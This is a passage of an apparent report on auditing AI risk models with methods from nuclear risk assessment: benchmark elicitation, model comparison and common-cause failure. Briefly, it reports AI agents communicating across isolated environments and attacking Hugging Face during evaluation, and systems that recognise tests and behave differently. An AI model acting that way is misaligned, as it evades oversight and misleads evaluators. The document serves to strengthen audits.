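An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to one number in a risk model. The nine cyber models extend the method to many numbers, in four steps:

1. Rank the benchmark's tasks from easiest to hardest.
2. Choose about five tasks across that range.
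3. For each task, ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one the AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate a number in the risk model, such as an attacker's chance of getting into a company's network. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers.
4. Join the estimates into a curve and read off the value for the system under audit.

For example, if experts put the chance of getting into the network at 4% for the third task and 10% for the fourth, a system whose ability lies halfway between the two would have an estimated chance of 7%.

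This step is the weakest in the model because nobody has data to check the curve against. Records of past attacks are patchy but describe real attacks, whereas the curve depends on experts imagining what an attacker could do with a system that may not exist yet. One of the nine experts gave an estimate for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The experts' estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the tasks got harder, so the model's results are least certain for the most capable systems.

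The benchmarks fit the risk poorly. Murray and colleagues considered 24 and used two: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither tests whether an AI system can trick a person into revealing a password, but the researchers had to use them for such steps as well. The method also assumes that a system that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which real systems often can't. Once a system solves every task, the curve cannot distinguish it from a more capable successor. Anthropic's autonomy tests reached a similar limit with Opus 4.6.

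An auditor can test parts of the curve with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the study's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. If novices with AI complete a step 30% of the time and the experts had predicted 5%, the auditor has reason to distrust the rest of the curve. But these studies are expensive, they cover only existing systems, and nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage.

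For steps that no study covers, the auditor should calculate the total with both the low and the high expert estimates. In the cyberattack example, if the estimated chance of success ranges from 0.005 to 0.08, the total ranges from 0.05 to 0.8 successful attacks a year. Comparing only the middle figure with a limit would leave out most of what the experts said.

### Little failure data and constant change

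Many people will doubt that a method from nuclear power can work for AI. Reactors come in a few designs with decades of failure data, while AI systems change from month to month and have caused few recorded incidents of the kind that matters most. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that validating a risk model requires comparing it with the very outcomes it is meant to help avoid.

The pace of change is the more manageable problem. A new release changes the developer's numbers for capability and safeguards, but not the damage from a past ransomware attack. Participants in the workshop generally wanted updates to follow events, such as the release of a much more capable system or the discovery that an assumption was wrong. An auditor would therefore need a list of assumptions with the evidence for each.

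Some changes affect the models' structure as well. SaferAI's models do not include defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks, which could make their estimates too high. They also work poorly for attacks that nobody makes today. If the number of attempts without AI is zero, multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, so the auditor has to estimate the number of attempts with AI directly.

The lack of data is a strong reason to distrust a coarse model's totals, but the model can still expose some mistakes, such as a missing path, even if those totals are wrong. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a risk model that begins when a system is released would have left that path out. A reference model with a standard entry for internal use would reveal the gap without any probabilities.

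Another is unsupported credit for safeguards. The auditor can run the model twice, once with no safeguards and once with the developer's figure for their effect. In the cyberattack example, successful attacks made with the system's help fall from 2 a year to 0.2, so the developer is claiming a tenfold reduction. If there were 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the results would be 20 and 2, and the claimed reduction would still be tenfold. The auditor can therefore ask for evidence of a tenfold reduction without knowing how many attempts there are. If the developer's tests show only that safeguards stop half of the attempts, they support a twofold reduction.

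Neither check shows whether the total risk is acceptable. An estimate that gives no credit for safeguards is still not an upper bound, because the model may leave out scenarios. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can still help if the same measures reduce risk most in each of them, even when their damage estimates differ. But if two models leave out the same path to harm, both could favor the wrong measures.

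## Comparing a reference model with a detailed analysis

An auditor who has built a reference model can compare it with the developer's detailed analysis, starting with the totals. However, the two totals may not measure the same thing, and even if they do, they can hide large disagreements. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) is an unusually thorough public example. Staff and contractors compared 11 SPAR models, covering 20 reactors, with the operators' own models, first by their totals and then component by component.

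### Making the models comparable

Both models need the same end state, the harm at which each scenario stops. If the developer counts every successful attack and the auditor counts only attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, the auditor's figure should be lower even if they agree about everything else.

The two totals also have to cover the same period. The original SPAR model of the Braidwood plant in Illinois gave a core damage frequency per hour of operation, which analysts converted to 94 in a million per year by assuming that the reactor ran 97% of the time. For an AI system, the auditor might have to estimate a yearly figure from one month of misuse data, and the month after a launch may not be typical. Both totals should also use the same type of central value, such as the mean.

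Boundary conditions can matter far more. Meléndez and colleagues applied Spain's generic model to a loss of outside power and varied the length of the outage. The chance of core damage was 166 in a million for an outage of more than three hours, and 2,430 in a million for one of more than 5.2 hours, when the batteries would run out. Two analysts using the same model could therefore get results that differ almost fifteenfold if they assumed different outage lengths. For an AI system, both models should describe the same version, users and safeguards. Analysts should also check how current each model is. Zoulis (2021), in *PRA Counterpart Meeting*, warned reactor operators that differences caused by outdated models could increase the time and resources needed for oversight and licensing.

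Finally, the models should have the same scope. The operator's model of the Surry plant in Virginia included flooding inside the plant, which the other operators' models left out, so analysts removed it before the comparison. An auditor could likewise remove internal use of an AI system if only one model includes it. But the risk from internal use would still exist, so the auditor should list everything removed from the comparison and review it separately.

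### Working down from the totals

Once the models are comparable, the auditor can work through them in this order:

1. Divide one total by the other.
2. Rank the scenarios in each model and check whether the same ones lead.
3. Match the cut sets that make up nearly all of the risk, and mark any that appear in only one model.
4. Compare the importance measures of each safeguard.
5. Compare the success criteria for each safeguard.
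6. Compare the input data, starting with the numbers that affect the total most.

The Spanish team also left failure data until last. A difference in an event tree can add or remove whole branches, so this order avoids arguments about failure rates on branches that may disappear.

The NRC lists comparing a SPAR model with the operator's model, cut set by cut set, as one way to validate the SPAR model. It also recommends numerical measures of how well the models agree. An auditor could also use the cut-off of 50 cut sets from the NRC's checks on new versions of SPAR models, though a simple AI risk model may have fewer than 50.

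#### Equal totals, different risks

Suppose the developer and the auditor both estimate 0.2 successful cyberattacks a year. As before, one in fifty of the attempts that get past the safeguards succeeds.

| Path past the safeguards | Detailed analysis | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user defeats the refusals and the filter misses the answer | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | −0.12 |
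| A trusted customer misuses an exempt account | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 | +0.06 |
| An outsider steals the password to an exempt account | 0 | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The differences between the two models cancel out in the total, but their absolute values add up to 0.24, which is more than either model's total.

The disagreement matters once the developer wants to reduce the risk. Suppose the limit is 0.105 attacks a year, which corresponds to a 10% annual chance of an attack, and the developer proposes a filter that never misses. This would leave 0.04 attacks a year according to the detailed analysis, well within the limit, but 0.16 according to the reference model, which is still too many.

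Importance measures help locate the disagreement. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. For a miss by the filter, it is 80% in the detailed analysis and 20% in the reference model. The filter's Birnbaum measure, which is the difference in risk between a filter that always fails and one that always works, is the same in both. If 20 attempts a year get past the refusals in each model, and 2% of those succeed when the filter misses them, the measure is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successful attacks a year. This measure does not depend on how often the filter fails, so the models' only disagreement about the filter is its miss rate. The developer used a miss rate of 0.4, and the auditor used the 0.1 from general testing, which ignores the dependency between the two safeguards. In this example, the auditor's model is wrong about the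 filter, and the developer's leaves out the stolen passwords.

Two models can treat a safeguard the same way and still give it different importance, because its importance also depends on which other safeguards each model includes. NRC staff give the example of a reactor's high-pressure injection system, which becomes less important if the analyst assumes that the fire pumps could also supply water. Similarly, the filter would matter less in a model that assumed staff could also spot and suspend abusive accounts.

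### Classifying the discrepancies

The auditor should identify the cause of each discrepancy and record whether that cause makes the developer's estimate higher or lower than the auditor's. Most causes can be recognised by their effect on the results.

| Kind | Example | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only one model includes internal use | A whole path appears in one model, and removing it closes the gap |
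| Boundary conditions | One model describes an older version of the safeguards | Many paths differ together, and using the same configuration closes the gap |
| Logic | One model joins two failures with AND, the other with OR | The same failures appear in different combinations |
| Success criteria | One working monitor is enough in one model, but the other requires two | A failure that is enough alone in one model needs a second failure in the other |
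| Data | The models take a miss rate from different tests | The cut sets match, but all those with one particular failure differ by the same factor |
| Human or adversary behaviour | One model assumes that attackers give up after a refusal | The gap is in paths that depend on persistence or on staff reacting in time |
| Dependency | Only one model links the failures of two safeguards | Single failure rates agree, but joint failures are much more frequent in one model |
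| Arithmetic | Someone enters a monthly figure as a yearly one | Nobody can reproduce the result from the inputs, and it may be wrong by a factor such as 12 or 100 |

These signs are only clues, because different causes can produce the same sign. For example, the filter's two miss rates look like a difference in data, but they may differ because only one of the tests involved users who had already defeated the refusals. To test a suspected cause, the auditor can change only that factor in one of the models, run it again and see how much the gap shrinks.

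### What the NRC learned from SPAR

If about 80% of the 79 SPAR models in 2013 gave core damage frequencies within a factor of two of the operators', about 16 did not. The NRC's quality plan attributes most of the differences to SPAR's use of industry averages where operators use their own plants' data. In some cases, a few modelling assumptions caused large differences.

The 2009 peer reviews add little to these figures, because the reviewers focused on recommending improvements and did not try to give an overall grade.

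The 2005 comparison is more revealing because it covered the models' importance measures as well as their totals. The NRC was testing a new index that estimates how much the core damage frequency has changed because safety equipment has become less reliable or has spent more time out of service. Operators calculate the index with importance measures from their own models, so NRC staff compared these with SPAR's. For eight of the 11 models, the totals were within a factor of two of each other. The importance measures were often much further apart, which the staff found somewhat surprising. The table gives SPAR's figure divided by the operator's for four of the plants.

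| Plant | Core damage frequency | Average Birnbaum measure of the most important components |
|---|---|---|
| Hope Creek | 1.89 | 1.12 |
| Braidwood | 3.12 | 0.64 |
| Salem | 1.68 | 0.23 |
| Surry | 1.33 | 0.01 |

At Surry, the totals were only a third apart, but SPAR's importance measures averaged about a hundredth of the operator's. Across all 11 models, SPAR gave the higher total in nine cases and the lower average importance in nine. So in this group SPAR was usually more pessimistic overall but usually gave less weight to a safeguard's failure. Part of the gap in importance was predictable, because many operators had fault trees for how a plant might lose its cooling water and the SPAR models had none. A cooling pump whose failure could start an accident therefore got less weight in SPAR.

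#### Tracing the causes

For each model, the staff compared cut sets, looked for what caused the differences, changed the SPAR model, or sometimes the operator's, and compared again. They noted that this could go on almost indefinitely, and stopped when the ratios for most of the important components were between 0.3 and 3. By then, the SPAR totals were on average 1.12 times the operators', down from 1.63. But agreement did not improve everywhere. At Surry, the average ratio for the most important components went from 0.01 to 5.28.

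Closer agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the staff had matched some of the operators' figures and assumptions in ways that the NRC's own modelling rules did not allow. They therefore sorted these changes into ten categories, put the NRC's usual values back one category at a time, and measured the effect. Only three had a large effect:

- At Braidwood, the operator assumed that one of two relief valves was enough for an emergency method of cooling the core, and SPAR required both. Restoring SPAR's rule raised its total from 1.11 to 2.02 times the operator's.
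- At Salem, the operator's frequency for losing cooling water was about 30 times lower than SPAR's. The category contained 13 changes, so others may have contributed.
- At Millstone 2, ten changes to how the models treated leaks of reactor coolant had a large combined effect. The staff did not work out which ones were responsible.

The NRC concluded that large differences came mainly from success criteria and the frequencies of initiating events. Twofold or threefold differences in the failure rates of individual components mattered much less. The 2013 plan attributes most differences to data, which is compatible with this finding because most differences were small. An AI auditor with little time should therefore start by checking the number of attempts a year and what counts as a safeguard working. An error in the number of attempts directly affects the total, while a wrong failure rate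 affects only some of the paths.

#### Mistakes in the data

The staff also built their own spreadsheet to check the industry's, and the results matched, so the formulas were sound. The data operators had entered were less reliable. One plant appeared to have reported the same failure in every quarter for three years, which counted it 12 times. Another had entered 8,080 hours of running time for a pump instead of 80.8.

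Some of the discrepancies appeared only in a plant-by-plant comparison. Operators reported that emergency diesel generators failed to start seven times in 2,533 attempts, and a separate industry database also recorded seven failures, in 2,650 attempts. But Surry accounted for two of the seven failures in the operators' reports and five of the seven in the database. Surry's two reactors share a generator, which the database left out of one reactor's record. This explains some of the difference in attempts but not why the database had more failures at Surry. An auditor who checks a developer's misuse figures against another source should compare them by product or customer group as well as in total.

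### The inspection notebooks

The NRC once used even simpler reference models. Inspectors had a notebook for each plant, which they used to estimate how serious a fault was before deciding whether a specialist needed to analyse it. The agency has since phased the notebooks out, but they are still a useful example of a model simple enough to work through by hand.

*USNRC's Significance Determination Process* (Gibbs, 2005) explains the method. The notebooks round every frequency and failure probability to a power of ten and express it as a score, where 2 means about 1 in 100. The inspector adds the scores along a sequence. An initiating event with a score of 1 and two layers of protection with scores of 4 and 3 give 8, or one core damage accident in 100 million years. To combine sequences, the inspector counts every three with the same score as one sequence with a score one lower. Three sequences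 with a score of 8 therefore count as 10 accidents in 100 million years, although they really add up to 3. The rule also drops remainders, so it can ignore one or two sequences that should have raised the result slightly. Gibbs describes the notebooks as typically conservative.

That was not a guarantee for any particular fault. In 2001, an NRC risk analyst, Troy Pruett, formally objected to the notebooks, and the agency eventually appointed a panel to review his concerns. *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) Concerning the Significance Determination Process* (Johnson, 2002) reports the panel's findings. About two years after inspectors began using the process, the NRC had benchmarked only about 18 of the 77 notebooks against operators' models. In at least one case, the latest round appeared to have introduced new overestimates and underestimates. The panel agreed that the notebooks could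 understate a fault, but thought specialists' reviews made the overall process adequate.

The panel wanted future benchmarking to cover sequences and cut sets, because the leading accidents sometimes differed between the notebooks, SPAR and the operators' models. It also wanted an independent review of the operators' models if the NRC was going to benchmark against them. This was a real concern because the notebooks were initially based on the operators' own studies. The panel considered the notebooks independent enough, mainly because of the later benchmarking. But if an AI auditor builds a reference model from developers' risk reports, it will agree with those developers partly because it used their reports.

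The panel also suggested giving every model the same standard problems. In the example with equal totals, an auditor could ask how much a month without the filter would add to the risk. The detailed analysis gives 0.02 successful attacks. In the reference model, 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 attempts a year would get through without the filter, resulting in 0.56 successful attacks a year instead of 0.20, so a month adds (0.56 − 0.20) ÷ 12 = 0.03. This reveals a disagreement between the models despite their equal totals, and the developer can answer the question without handing over its model.

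### Comparing similar systems

An auditor who checks several developers can also compare their results with one another. Since the Fukushima accident, Japan has required operators to publish a risk assessment every five years. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the core damage frequencies of 11 Japanese reactors with those of 26 American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. They left out external hazards such as earthquakes, and subtracted internal flooding from the American figures where they could identify it.

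The Japanese average was 2.5 in a million per year and the American average was 23.6, about nine times as high. The American figures that the researchers list plant by plant actually average about 17.6 in a million, which would make the ratio about seven. Either way, the gap is too wide to ignore, and the researchers looked for explanations in public documents:

- **Age of the assessments:** most of the American ones are older, but older assessments did not consistently give higher results.
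- **Failure data:** Japanese failure rates are lower for several important components, in some cases by about ten times, but not for all of them.
- **Causes of accidents:** loss of electrical power accounts for much of the risk at many American plants, but several still have much higher figures than the Japanese plants without it.
- **Equipment:** an earlier assessment found that the emergency facilities added after Fukushima reduce the frequency by about half. Some Japanese plants also have automatic switching of cooling water or an extra relief valve, but so do some American ones.

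Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low Japanese figures reflect a combination of data, modelling choices and credit for equipment, and are not a direct measure of safety. They did not recalculate any of the models, so they could not estimate how much each factor contributes, nor could they examine maintenance, human error or common-cause failures in detail. Some of the difference could therefore be real. If Japanese operators maintain their pumps better, for instance, the lower failure rates would be correct.

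The history of the estimates is another reason for suspicion. For many of the Japanese reactors, the latest figures are higher than those from 2004, while American estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s. Narukawa and colleagues think this may mean that the data and assumptions behind the earlier Japanese assessments were not defensible enough.

An AI developer whose estimate is ten times lower than its competitors' should likewise have to explain the difference, but the auditor should not assume the estimate is wrong. Comparison also depends on a varied group. The highest Japanese figure is less than six times the lowest, so an auditor who looked only at Japan might have seen nothing unusual. If all AI developers rely on the same optimistic test results, comparing their estimates will not reveal that the results are optimistic.

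### Which differences to pursue

An auditor cannot trace every difference, and only those that could change a decision are worth pursuing. The NRC rates equipment problems by how much they add to the core damage frequency. According to Gibbs, the rating is green for an increase of less than 1 in a million per year, white for 1 to 10 in a million, yellow for 10 to 100 in a million, and red for anything higher.

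A ratio alone does not show whether a difference could change the rating. If the operator's figure is 0.01 in a million and SPAR's is three times as high, they differ by 0.02 in a million, and both are well within the green range. If the operator's figure is 1 in a million, the same ratio means they differ by 2 in a million. The NRC therefore subtracted one figure from the other and divided the difference by 1 in a million, the boundary between green and white. It considered a value above 0.5 likely to change a rating if equipment failed, and a value below 0.1 unlikely to.

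By this measure, many of the differences hardly mattered. At Surry, the gap in importance measures had little effect on the index on average. Of 100 ratings, only three or four differed between the original SPAR models and the operators' models (the NRC's text and its table give different counts). But in one serious case, the system that removes heat from one of Braidwood's reactors, the operator's model gave 2.3 in a million (white) and the original SPAR model gave 35 in a million (yellow). The rule about relief valves was enough to change the rating. A rating at Surry also differed, even though the average effect there was small, so an auditor should calculate the effect for each safeguard separately.

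The same approach works for an AI developer that has set a limit. Suppose the developer estimates a total of 0.05 successful attacks a year and its limit is 0.105. If the auditor's estimate is three times as high for a path that contributes 0.001, the total rises to 0.052, and the auditor can note the difference and move on. If the path contributes 0.04, the same threefold difference raises the total to 0.13, which exceeds the limit. The auditor should also add up the differences that seem too small to pursue, because six that each add 0.01 would bring the total to 0.11, which is also over the limit.

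If the developer has set no limit, the auditor can ask whether a difference would change the decision to release the system or the choice of which safeguard to improve first. If a path appears in only one model, its estimate may be little more than a guess, so the auditor should use the highest credible value when deciding whether to investigate.

Johnson's panel doubted that the NRC could meaningfully distinguish 1 in a million from 10 in a million when the notebooks rounded their inputs to powers of ten and the figures for human error were so uncertain. It recommended an uncertainty analysis for important decisions, though not for minor faults. AI risk estimates are at least as uncertain. If either model's plausible range includes the limit, the auditor should treat the decision as open, even if both best estimates fall on the same side of it.

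## Finding dependencies that a model leaves out

Comparing two risk models can reveal a dependency that only one of them includes. If both models leave out the same dependency, they can agree and both be wrong. An auditor therefore has to search for missing dependencies directly, starting wherever an analyst has multiplied two failure probabilities.

### What multiplication assumes

The chance that safeguards A and B both fail is the chance that A fails, multiplied by the chance that B fails when A has failed:

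P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

To estimate how often safeguards A and B both fail, analysts often multiply A's overall failure rate by B's. This is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that A's failure makes B's neither more nor less likely. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time. Both fail 1% of the time if the failures are independent, 10% if they happen in exactly the same cases, and 0% if B always works when A fails. An analyst who knows only the two overall rates can't narrow the range any further. In general, the probability that both fail is at most the smaller of the two rates and at least their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative.

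The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in one in ten if their failures always coincide. No developer could confirm a rate of one in 10 billion by testing, so that figure would depend almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

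In the cyberattack example, a filter that missed 10% of the 98 attempts from ordinary accounts would miss about 10, so from 0 to 10 attempts could get past both safeguards. If the safeguards failed independently, we would expect 2 attempts to get past both, but 8 did.

A dependency can also lower the risk. The two methods of getting into a network work 30% and 20% of the time. An attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time if they are independent, but only 30% if the weaker method works only on networks where the stronger one also works. For an attacker who needs both methods to work, the same dependency raises the chance of success from 6% to 20%. Auditors should therefore start with the AND gates in a fault tree, because leaving out a dependency there usually makes the estimate too low.

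### Common-cause failure

Nuclear analysts seldom know exactly how the failures of two pumps are linked, so they estimate what share of failures have a common cause. The beta-factor model calls this share β. If each safeguard has a total failure probability of p, it fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p and together with its twin with probability βp. The chance that both fail is:

((1 − β)p)² + βp

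With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.00108. This is about eleven times the 0.0001 that assuming independence would give, even though nine in ten failures of each safeguard are unrelated to the other safeguard.

Adding a third identical safeguard would reduce the joint failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because in this model a common cause disables all three. An analyst who assumed independence would expect a hundredfold reduction. Halving β would help far more, reducing the joint failure probability for two safeguards to 0.00059.

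The NRC uses a related method, the alpha-factor model, in which a common cause can disable only some members of a group. For two components, the formula is the same. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) shows how to update the estimate after a failure. If one of the two safeguards has failed, the chance that the other fails is (1 − β)p + β, or about 0.11, compared with 0.01 before anyone knew of the failure.

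AI has no equipment records like the NRC's for estimating β, and a figure for pumps does not apply to the filters on an AI system. An auditor can instead calculate the largest β that would keep the result acceptable. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and both may fail together in at most 0.05% of cases, β has to stay below about 4%. The developer then has to provide evidence that so few failures have a shared cause.

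#### How broadly to define a cause

A common-cause failure requires a shared cause and a coupling factor, the NRC's term for something that exposes all the components to that cause, such as the same design, maintenance crew or environment. Operators and the NRC often disagree about how broadly to define the cause.

In one case, an emergency diesel generator failed to start because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Nobody had recently painted the plant's other generator, so the failure looked independent. NRC staff treated it as a possible common-cause failure. They attributed it to workers not checking the generator after maintenance, and the same requirement to check applied to both generators. On a different schedule, painters might have disabled both. A shared cause can also produce different faults. For example, a badly controlled procedure could leave one valve with a wrong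 switch setting and an identical valve with badly fitted packing.

Suppose an update stops an AI developer's filter from reading one type of file, and the developer shows that its other safeguards can still read it. The auditor should also ask whether anyone retests safeguards after updates. If nobody does, the next update could disable another safeguard in a different way.

When one generator fails and the other then passes a test, the NRC still doesn't rule out a common cause. One reason is that analysts who treated every success as certain would calculate zero risk for any incident without core damage. But the rule can overstate the risk in a particular case. The NRC acknowledges that its figures average over many kinds of cause and may be too high or too low for any one of them. An AI auditor could let a passed test lower the estimated chance of a shared failure without reducing it to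 zero.

### Shared uncertainty

Two safeguards may fail independently and still need a correction, because the analyst may be unsure of both failure rates for the same reason. Suppose both safeguards use a new technique, and the analyst thinks it equally likely that both fail 1% of the time or that both fail 19% of the time. The average rate is 10%, which suggests that both fail together in 1% of cases. But the analyst has to square the rates before averaging them:

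(0.01² + 0.19²) ÷ 2 = (0.0001 + 0.0361) ÷ 2 = 0.0181

The correct figure is 1.81%, nearly twice as high, because a failure of one safeguard is evidence that the higher rate is the true one. It raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 95%, and the chance that the other safeguard fails from 10% to 18.1%.

For two safeguards, the correction equals the variance of the failure rate, so it is larger when the analyst is less certain of that rate. Relative to the product of the averages, the correction also grows with the number of safeguards. Three safeguards that share this uncertainty all fail together in 0.34% of cases on average, more than three times the 0.1% from multiplying their average failure rates.

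Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. An auditor can check the developer's code to see whether inputs that come from the same evidence share a draw, as they should. If a simulation draws the two failure rates separately, the average probability of joint failure is 0.01, but if it draws one value and uses it for both, the average is 0.0181.

### Where dependencies hide

#### Shared support systems

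Several safety systems in a reactor may need the same electricity or cooling water. Analysts usually include these links in their fault trees because they can see them in the plant's design. In an AI company, two monitors may read the same activity log. If each monitor fails 2% of the time, and half of those failures happen because the log is down, both fail at least 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates as if the failures were independent gives only 0.04%. The fault tree should show the log's failure as a single event beneath both monitors. If the analyst enters it twice under different names, the software will treat it as two independent failures.

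Physical or digital separation can also be weaker than it looks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, describes how OpenAI agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. An auditor should ask for tests of the isolation before accepting that agents will fail independently.

#### Shared data and training

Developers often use one AI model to check another, which works poorly if both miss the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%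 for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to agree more. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend. A developer that buys a filter from another supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

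Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked an answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. If a developer measures its filter's miss rate using a judge model similar to the filter, the judge could miss the same cases, and the developer would then report too few misses.

These results describe which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong. A risk model needs the chance that both are wrong, so the results don't supply a joint failure rate for safeguards. This measure would be useless for filters that only allow or block, because two filters that both miss an attack have necessarily given the same answer.

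Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI systems safe for shared weaknesses, using seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses. These were training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. The comparison relies on the researchers' judgement, and they call it exploratory. It can help in choosing which safeguards to test together, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail at the same time.

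#### One test behind several claims

A developer might cite the same tests to show that its AI system refuses harmful requests, does not sabotage its users' work and does not hide its abilities. If the system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, all three claims lose support. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false. Treating the claims as independent gives a 0.1% chance that all three are false, but if they can only be false together, because the system recognises tests, the chance is 10%.

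In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR raised the problem that a system might recognise when it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the system might recognise those too. An auditor can look for evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves in a test, such as records of real use. To find claims that rely on the same evidence, auditors can list the evidence for each claim and mark every item that appears more than once.

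#### An attacker who chooses

Unlike accidents, deliberate attacks target the weakest safeguard. Suppose a developer has three products whose safeguards fail against 1%, 2% and 12% of attacks. The average failure rate is 5%, but an attacker who compares the products will choose the one with the 12% rate. Strengthening the other two would not reduce that attacker's chance of success.

Attackers also learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone whose first 100 phishing attempts fail and who uses what they learned to design the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. The auditor should therefore ask whether the people who tested a safeguard could see why their attempts failed and try again, as a real attacker would.

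#### Experts who share sources

Averaging several experts' estimates cancels their separate mistakes but leaves the ones they share. If n experts' errors are equally large and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. SaferAI's cyber project had a single model play five invented experts, whose errors may be even more correlated, so an auditor should not treat their agreement as five separate confirmations.

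Human experts can also share mistakes, particularly if they have all read the same few incident reports. The auditor can ask each expert which sources they used and look for someone who relies on different evidence.

### How to search

The auditor can start with each cut set that contains two or more failures and ask what could cause those failures together. A grid makes the search more systematic. This one covers the cyberattack example and adds staff who review suspicious accounts.

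| Possible shared cause | Refusals | Filter | Staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user disguises the request as ordinary work | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| The account is exempt from automated checks | Off | Off | Works |
| The refusals and the filter come from similar models | Can fail | Can fail | Works |
| The activity log stops | Work | Works | Fails |

Any row in which more than one safeguard can fail shows a possible dependency. Disguised requests deserve the most attention here because they can defeat all three safeguards.

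The auditor then asks the developer for conditional failure rates. For example, the staff's miss rate should be measured on attacks that have got past both automated safeguards.

If the developer has only separate rates, someone has to test the safeguards together, which can take many attempts. If the refusals stop 99% of attacks, only about ten of every 1,000 will reach the filter. Even if the filter stops all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the testers would need about 300 attacks that defeat the refusals, and the filter would have to stop every one. It is better to collect attacks that have beaten the refusals and try those on the filter than to switch the refusals off. Switching them off would produce more cases, but most would be requests that the refusals would have stopped, so the test wouldn't show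 how well the filter stops the attacks that get past them.

Finally, the auditor can rerun the risk model with full dependence, so that the safeguards fail together as often as their separate rates allow. In the cyberattack example, treating the refusals and the filter as independent gives 0.08 successful attacks a year. Under full dependence, about 10 attempts get past both safeguards and 2 come from exempt accounts, which gives about 0.24. The limit of 0.105 lies between these results, so the decision depends on how closely the two safeguards' failures are linked. If both results had been below the limit, the auditor could have stopped investigating the dependence.

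The full-dependence result is an upper bound only if the separate rates are right. If the filter's 10% miss rate came from tests much easier than real attacks, the filter could miss all 20 attempts that defeat the refusals, and the total would be 0.44.

The auditor should make these changes before the software calculates the cut sets. Programs often discard combinations of failures below a chosen probability, so a pair whose multiplied probabilities fell below that cutoff may already be missing from the results.

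### When the assumed dependency is too strong

Analysts trying not to miss a dependency can overstate dependencies instead. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) describes how this happened in some SPAR models. To avoid underestimating common-cause failures, the modellers put the same diesel generators into several overlapping groups, as many as seven at one plant, which could count a shared failure more than once. They also assumed that generators at neighbouring reactors were as closely linked as those within a single reactor. In some assessments, this link between reactors contributed more to the risk than anything else.

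NRC staff checked the assumption against records from 1989 to 2021. Of 341 common-cause failures, only 10 had affected similar equipment at neighbouring reactors at about the same time. Until better estimates are ready, the staff recommend multiplying the factors for shared failures between reactors by 0.1. At one plant with four generators, this lowers the estimated chance that a common cause disables all four from 46 to 4.6 in a million. If one generator has failed, the estimate falls from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 6,000.

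The correction is uncertain. The search could miss a shared cause that had disabled only one component at each reactor. The total of 341 presumably also includes failures at plants with only one reactor, where a failure could not have spread to a neighbouring reactor. The link is also stronger for some equipment than for others. Two of the five recorded failures in which debris bypassed a cooling-water strainer involved neighbouring reactors. The NRC advises a factor of 0.2 or more in such cases, and recommends that analysts test how much the choice of factor changes the result.

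Some of the paper's modelling rules could still make estimates too low. SPAR models do not link similar parts in different systems, such as valves of the same type. The paper also recommends leaving out a link between pumps with different kinds of motor, although worn packing had disabled both kinds at one plant in 1998. The staff judged there was too little data to model the link well and asked analysts to treat it as an uncertainty.

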